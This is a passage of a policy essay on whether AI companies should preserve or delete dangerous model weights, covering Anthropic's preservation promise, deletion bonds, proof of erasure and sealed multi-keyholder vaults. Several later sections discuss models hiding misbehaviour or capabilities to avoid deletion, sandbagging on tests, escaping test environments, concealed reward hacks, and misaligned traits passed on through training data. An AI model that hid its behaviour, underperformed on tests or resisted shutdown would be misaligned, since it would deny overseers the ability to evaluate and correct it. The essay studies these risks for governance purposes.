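None of Anthropic's four reasons for preserving old models is that they might earn money again, but it does mention being able to make past models available. Since storage is so cheap, the promise also suits its financial interest. A promise to delete a valuable model would require it to act against that interest. If Anthropic went bankrupt and closed, the preservation promise would lapse just when its creditors had a reason to sell the weights.

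### Haggstrom's objection

Anthropic's announcement contains no exception for dangerous models. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom imagines Anthropic releasing a model called Claude Opus 5 and only later discovering that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons, breaking into computers or improving itself. Anthropic would have to shut the model down quickly. Haggstrom argues that if the danger were severe enough, the company should also break its promise and destroy the weights, and that if such a situation is plausible, it should never have made the promise.

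Haggstrom takes the possible welfare of models seriously but rejects the argument about models that try to avoid shutdown. In Haggstrom's view, a company that has to choose its policies so as not to provoke an AI should not have built that AI. This is a reasonable criticism of building such a model, but it is less helpful once the model exists, because the company may still be safer if it removes a motive for dangerous behaviour.

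The secure offline storage discussed earlier is the obvious reply to Haggstrom's main objection. Two laboratories still keep smallpox virus under similarly heavy guard. Haggstrom accepts that such storage may sometimes be sensible, but wants the company to weigh its benefits against the risk of theft without an earlier promise distorting the decision.

In the earlier worked example, secure storage was better for society than deletion, which was better than cheap storage. A promise to keep weights is therefore much safer if it comes with a high standard of storage security. Anthropic's preservation promise sets no such standard. The company's scaling policy includes security measures, but the company no longer has to delete a model if those measures prove inadequate.

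### Whether a company can make both promises

Between November 2025 and February 2026, both promises could have applied to the same model. Anthropic might have discovered after releasing a model that it needed much stronger security than the company could provide, even on an isolated network. Version 2.2 of its policy would then have required the company to delete the weights, while the preservation promise would have required it to keep them. Neither document included a rule for which promise took priority. Anthropic is not known to have faced this situation.

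A company can make both promises if it states which takes priority. It could promise to keep the weights of every released model as long as it can store them to a stated standard, and to delete them if it no longer can. Users, researchers and possibly the models themselves would still get most of what Anthropic offered them in November 2025, because few models are likely to be so dangerous and so hard to protect that the company would have to delete them.

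An exception would weaken the assurance of preservation for the models that might react worst to the prospect of deletion. If bad behaviour led to deletion, a model that wanted to survive would have a reason to hide it. Basing the decision on how well the company can store the model would only reduce this problem, because more capable models need better storage and a model could still benefit from hiding its capabilities. That incentive is a reason to choose the condition for deletion carefully, but not a reason to preserve a model that someone could steal and use to kill large numbers of people.

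Since February 2026, Anthropic has had only the promise to preserve model weights, which avoids the contradiction. If it released a model and then found that it could not secure the weights, its only explicit written commitment about them would be to preserve them.

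## How a promise to delete could be made to hold

When a company promises to delete a dangerous model, it does not yet know what the model will be worth. It has to keep the promise after training, when the model may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic dropped its deletion promise before any known model had tested it.

### Why companies break sensible promises

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained a problem that economists call time inconsistency, in which the best policy to announce may not be the best one to carry out. Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain. If it announced that it would never pay for dams there, and people believed it, they would build elsewhere. But if people build there anyway, protecting the houses is better than letting them flood. People foresee this, so they build, and the government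 pays for the dams.

In Kydland and Prescott's two-period model, people's choices in the first period depend partly on the policy they expect in the second. By the second period those choices are in the past, so a policymaker who then picks the best available policy ignores how expectations of it affected them. The result is worse than the best plan unless that effect was zero or did not matter. This can happen even if the policymaker is neither selfish nor short-sighted.

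A deletion promise can fail in the same way. Suppose the promise is worth $100 million to a company before training, because it attracts researchers and reassures regulators, and the company sees a 10% chance that the model will turn out to be dangerous. In the worked example of a shelved model, the company gained an expected $230 million by keeping the weights. Honouring the promise would therefore cost $23 million on average, well below the $100 million it brings in. But if the model does turn out to be dangerous, the researchers have already joined, and the company gains an expected $230 million by breaking the promise. Outsiders who foresee this will not believe the promise, and the company will not get its $100 million. The company would therefore be better off if it could make itself unable to break the promise.

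Reputation can partly enforce the promise. If breaking it would cost the company more than $230 million in lost trust, the company will delete the model without any other penalty. That is hard to count on, since a new chief executive or owner may care little about a predecessor's promise, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing after it dropped its promise.

Letting someone who represents the public decide removes only part of the temptation to break the promise. The threat of deletion may encourage a company to train safer models, but once a dangerous model exists, even someone acting for the public may prefer to store it very securely. In the example, that was better for society than deleting it.

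### The parts of a deletion promise

| Part | What it settles | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which test result or event requires deletion | The wording is vague, or the model hides its abilities during the test |
| Judge | Who decides whether the model has met the trigger | The company judges itself, or several judges disagree |
| Executor | Who destroys the copies | Staff overlook a checkpoint, or a partner refuses to delete its copy |
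| Proof | How outsiders know that the weights are gone | The evidence covers only the copies that the company declared |
| Penalty | What the company loses by keeping the model | The company gains more from the model than it loses |
| Exceptions | When the company may wait | A temporary exception never ends |

A trigger such as "unacceptable risk" leaves the company free to decide afterwards what is acceptable. A better one would name the test, the score, the evaluator and the number of days the company has to respond. Even a precise trigger can miss a model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly on it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this problem in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

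An open-ended exception can delay destruction for years, as it did with smallpox. The World Health Assembly, through which governments direct the World Health Organization (WHO), agreed in 1996 and again in 1999 that the remaining stocks of the virus should be destroyed. In 2011 it postponed the choice of a date by three years, but repeated that destruction should follow once "crucial research" was complete, according to CIDRAP's *WHA delays decision on smallpox virus destruction* (2011). In 2014 the WHO's two advisory committees on smallpox disagreed about whether to destroy the stocks, and health ministers postponed the decision again and set up a third committee, according to KFF's *WHO postpones decision on destruction of smallpox stocks* (2014).

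Each delay may have been reasonable, because the research could help doctors in an outbreak. But nobody had defined when the research would be finished, and no single body had the authority to make the final decision. By 2016 laboratories could make the virus from public information using common procedures, so destroying the stocks would have achieved less than in 1996. With a dangerous AI model, others could probably build an equivalent much sooner.

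A deletion promise could avoid this by having the exception expire on a fixed date. The executor would then delete the weights unless the judge had published reasons for an extension. A court case could still delay deletion, because the company may have to keep the model as evidence.

### How large a bond would have to be

A company can give its promise financial weight by depositing a bond with an independent party, which keeps the money if the company keeps the model. In the example the bond has to be more than $230 million to change the company's choice. This assumes that the company is certain to lose the bond. If the chance that someone discovers the breach and collects the money is d, the bond B must be large enough that

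d × B > $230 million.

With an even chance of discovery, B would have to exceed $460 million.

The right size for the bond also depends on V, the extra profit a repaired model would earn. If V were $2 billion instead of $1 billion, the company would gain $530 million by keeping the model, and a $230 million bond would no longer deter it. Nobody knows V before training, so it would be safer to base the bond on a high estimate and return part of the money as the model ages.

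A bond is more secure than a fine because the company hands over the money in advance and cannot take it back or leave it unpaid by going bankrupt. The drawback is that a bond ties up a lot of money. If the company could earn 10% a year elsewhere, a $230 million bond would cost it $23 million a year. Anthropic could easily afford that, but many start-ups could not.

### Oil wells with bonds that were too small

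Companies that drill for oil and gas on US federal land have to post bonds before they start. They get the money back if they plug the wells and restore the land. If a company goes bankrupt first, the Bureau of Land Management uses the bond to pay for the clean-up.

For decades the bonds were far too small. The average bond was $2,122 per well in 2018, according to *Oil and Gas* (2019), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO estimated that cleaning up a well cost about $20,000 at the low end and $145,000 at the high end, Petroleum News reported. Of the bonds GAO could link to wells, 84% were probably too small to cover the work, so companies could lose less by forfeiting the bond than by cleaning up. Between July 2017 and April 2019 the bureau identified 89 more wells whose operators had left it to pay for the cleanup.

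The main cause was that the bureau had kept the minimum bond for a single lease at $10,000 since 1960, without adjusting it for inflation. The bureau could demand more from risky companies but rarely did, and 82% of bonds stayed at the minimum, according to *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026), a fact sheet from the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense.

In 2024 the Bureau of Land Management raised the minimum bond to $150,000 for a lease and $500,000 for all of a company's wells in one state. Two years later it proposed going back to the old amounts. In *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), it argued that high bonds tie up money that companies could spend on production, and that it can raise individual bonds after regular reviews. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the federal government, reported that small operators had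 also complained that bond sellers did not make the higher amounts affordable. The bureau has tightened its reviews, so they may work better than before, but its record of leaving bonds at the minimum gives reason for doubt.

In 2023, just before the increase, the bonds covered about 5% of the average clean-up cost. At 5% of the necessary $230 million, a deletion bond would be less than $12 million, and the company would treat it as a modest fee for keeping the model. The AI industry could press for lower bonds with the same argument about tied-up capital. A contract formula linked to the model's expected profit would be harder to erode than a minimum that an agency has to keep updating.

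Money from a forfeited well bond can pay someone else to plug the well, but a company that forfeits a deletion bond still has the model. The contract would therefore have to keep the duty to delete in force after forfeiture, for instance by requiring a further payment for every month that the weights exist.

### How to prove that weights are gone

An auditor can check that a company followed a deletion procedure, but nobody can prove that no copy of a file remains anywhere. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) presents a system that removes selected training data from a language model and keeps detailed records of every step. Even so, removing the data from one store does not establish that it is gone from backups, caches, checkpoints and other copies.

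Computer scientists have found ways to prove that a single device has erased its memory. An inspector can send the device enough random data to fill its memory, then ask for an answer that it can compute only if it has stored all of that data. A correct answer means the old contents have been overwritten. According to *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019), such methods commonly assume that the device gets no outside help during the test. They also can't show whether there is a second copy in another building.

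Inspectors could instead look for signs that someone is still running the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes certificates that AI chips could produce to show what they had been running. These might expose a supposedly deleted model running on computers the company had declared. They would not cover undeclared computers, so preventing use there would require manufacturers to build tamper-proof chips that block forbidden work wherever they are installed.

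A model is much easier to delete if few copies ever existed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that many people end up with access to a large model's weights because so many teams contribute to it. It recommends giving access only to those who need it, and only for as long as they need it. A company could also encrypt every stored copy from the start and keep the key in a few tamper-resistant devices. Destroying those devices would make all the encrypted copies useless at once, including any that staff had forgotten.

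Outsiders can watch that kind of destruction. On 12 August 2026, the organisation that manages the top level of the internet's address system destroyed two such devices in California. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the recorded livestream, audit camera footage, the annotated script and a certificate of destruction. The key was not deleted, because it survives in newer devices, but an AI company could copy the procedure. Witnesses would still have to trust the company that nobody had saved an unencrypted copy of the model earlier, for example while it was running.

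### Sealed storage that no one can open alone

The main alternative to deletion is to seal the weights offline and require several independent parties to agree before anyone can use them. The internet's address system already protects its most important key this way. The key, which confirms that address records are genuine, is stored at two guarded American facilities on devices that never connect to a network. Each facility has seven outside keyholders, and three of them must take part before staff can use a device, according to APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021). Seven other people hold parts of a recovery key for use after a disaster.

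APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by one of the keyholders, mentions two weak points. A safe's lock once failed and delayed a ceremony by two days. Both facilities are in the United States, so the US government could stop foreign keyholders from reaching them. If an AI company chose its keyholders from one country, or from its own investors, having many of them would provide less independent control than it seemed to.

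Keyholders also lose keys. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to annul an election because one of its three trustees had lost a key and the system needed all three keys. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that the association would repeat the vote with a system that needs only two of the three keys.

Such a system can represent the secret as the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each of three people receives one other point on the line. Any two of them can draw the line and find the secret, but one person alone learns nothing about it, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. A system that requires three people uses a curve that takes three points to define.

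Suppose each keyholder has a 5% chance of losing a key and a 5% chance of taking a bribe, independently of the others. If a vault needs all three of its keyholders, there is a 14% chance that nobody can open it and about a 1 in 8,000 chance that all three take bribes. If it needs any three of five, the chance of losing access falls to 0.12%, but the chance of a corrupt opening rises to 0.12% because there are more possible trios. The internet's managers cannot risk losing their key, but losing access to a dangerous model would amount to deleting it by accident, so its vault can require more keyholders to open it.

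A company could also split the weights themselves so that each party holds a different part of the model, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes. But someone with a large part might be able to retrain the rest, and how much that would cost is a research question. A share of an encryption key, on its own, would not help its holder rebuild the model.

### What sealed storage would be worth

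Suppose sealed storage doubles the storage cost in the worked example to $40 million and cuts the chance of a disaster to a tenth. All the probabilities cover the same period.

| | Original storage | Sealed storage |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of storage | $20 million | $40 million |
| Chance of a disaster | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Society's expected loss from a disaster | $550 million | $55 million |
| Society's total expected cost | $570 million | $95 million |
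| Expected profit from keeping the model | $300 million | $300 million |
| Society's net result | −$270 million | +$205 million |
| Company's net result | +$230 million | +$255 million |

Keeping the model is now better for society than deleting it. The company gains too, because its expected loss from a disaster falls by $45 million while storage costs only $20 million more. But these figures don't include the value to the company of being able to access the weights whenever it likes, which it gives up. If that access were worth $100 million to the company, only a bond of more than $75 million would make it choose the vault.

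The result depends heavily on the assumed tenfold reduction in risk. A vault protects against theft, but some of the original risk came from a company releasing the model after a failed repair. If such releases made up half the risk and the vault did not reduce that half, the chance of a disaster would fall only to 0.275%. Society's expected cost would then be about $343 million, and deletion would be better. The keyholders would therefore need expert advice on whether the repair had worked and the power to refuse a release.

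The calculation also assumes that no copies exist outside the vault and that the restrictions do not prevent a repair. If the restrictions reduced the chance of a repair from 30% to below 9.5%, deletion would again be better. The profit comes at most once, while storage costs money in every period. If the model's value fell thirteenfold in a year, as the cost of AI performance did in Roodman's measurements, the expected profit after a year would be about $23 million, less than the cost of storage alone. Sealed storage should have an end date unless researchers still need the model.

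### Whether strict triggers discourage testing

A company that must delete any model that fails a test has a reason not to run the test. If deleting the model would lose the company $230 million and the chance of failure is 10%, skipping the test saves it an expected $23 million. GovAI saw a similar incentive in Anthropic's old policy.

The promise can remove part of this incentive by counting a missing test as a failed one and requiring an outside evaluator to run the tests. This works less well for dangers that nobody has listed in advance, because only the company's own staff may think to look for them. The company has less to fear from reporting such dangers honestly if a failed test leads to sealed storage instead of immediate deletion, since it keeps most of the model's value. The bond holder could also return part of the bond to a company that reports a danger itself.

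### Copies and models trained on the original

Deletion achieves little if the danger survives in another model. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained one language model on number sequences that another had written. The trained model picked up the other's preference for owls, although the numbers had no apparent connection with owls. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a later version of the study, reports that misaligned behaviour can also be transmitted this way, and that the effect persists when the researchers remove references to the trait from the data. A company that deleted a deceptive model might find the same tendency in a successor trained on harmless-looking text the old model had produced.

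A model trained on another model's output picks up its hidden traits mainly when both started from the same base, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). The study attributes this transfer to a small shift in the source model's internal calculations, which the training reproduces in the trained one. A rival's unrelated model is therefore less likely to inherit a hidden trait, though it can still learn dangerous skills from answers that openly contain them. The company's own next model is at greater risk, because it may well share a base with the deleted one.

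The promise should therefore require the company to record which models it trained on the dangerous model's output, and to test them for the same fault. Deleting all of them automatically would be excessive, much like the rule for unlawful data that Wilf-Townsend criticises. If a thief already has the weights, deleting the original no longer prevents misuse, and researchers may need the original to work out defences. Deletion is most useful early, while the company still controls every copy.

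### Whether models would learn to hide misbehaviour

After OpenAI quarantined its research model, some people on social media worried that future models would learn to conceal misbehaviour to avoid the same fate. *Future agents shouldn't care about being undeployed for misbehavior* replies that companies take nearly all models offline before long, so a model loses little by going offline early. A model that cares about the wider world has far more to gain from AI development going well. But the argument assumes that the company keeps the weights, so it supports quarantine and not deletion. It also assumes that models would reason this way.

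Google has some evidence that training pressure on a model's written reasoning can produce concealment. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's Gemini 4 report about a small training run, not part of any product, that applied such pressure. During the run, the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. In a comparable run without that pressure, the share was about the same at the end as at the start.

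That experiment changed the model through training, whereas a deleted model can't learn from its deletion. Deletion could still affect later models, because their training data may describe it and because a company that builds only on models that pass its tests may favour those that are good at passing. Keeping the test results out of training reduces the second problem. Storing a badly behaved model instead of deleting it weakens the motive to hide and lets researchers find out how the model avoided detection. Haggstrom objects to letting an AI's likely reaction shape policy at all, but the research value alone is enough reason to store the model.

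### Which dangers call for deletion

In the worked example, the best choice for society depends on D, the total harm from a disaster, including the company's own loss. With the other figures unchanged, ordinary shelving is best if D is below about $4.4 billion, because sealed storage would cost more than the harm it prevents. Sealed storage is best if D is between about $4.4 billion and $520 billion. Above that, deletion is best, because the expected harm from even a 0.05% chance of disaster is greater than what the model is likely to earn.

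Ordinary shelving is enough for a model like the flattering GPT-4o update, which would be of little use to a thief. It is also enough for a model with a dangerous skill once anyone can download another model that is equally good at it.

Sealed storage suits a model that deceives its testers or breaks out of its test environment, because most of the danger comes from running such a model and researchers have the most to learn from it. Storage also suits a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers, as long as defenders can use the time to repair their software. Storage needs to be funded in advance so that, if the company goes bankrupt, its creditors cannot decide what happens to the weights.

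Deletion is right for a model that could help a small group kill very large numbers of people, if no public model can already do the same and nobody expects a fix soon. It is also right for a less dangerous model that still needs to be kept in a vault, if the company cannot provide one or find independent keyholders.
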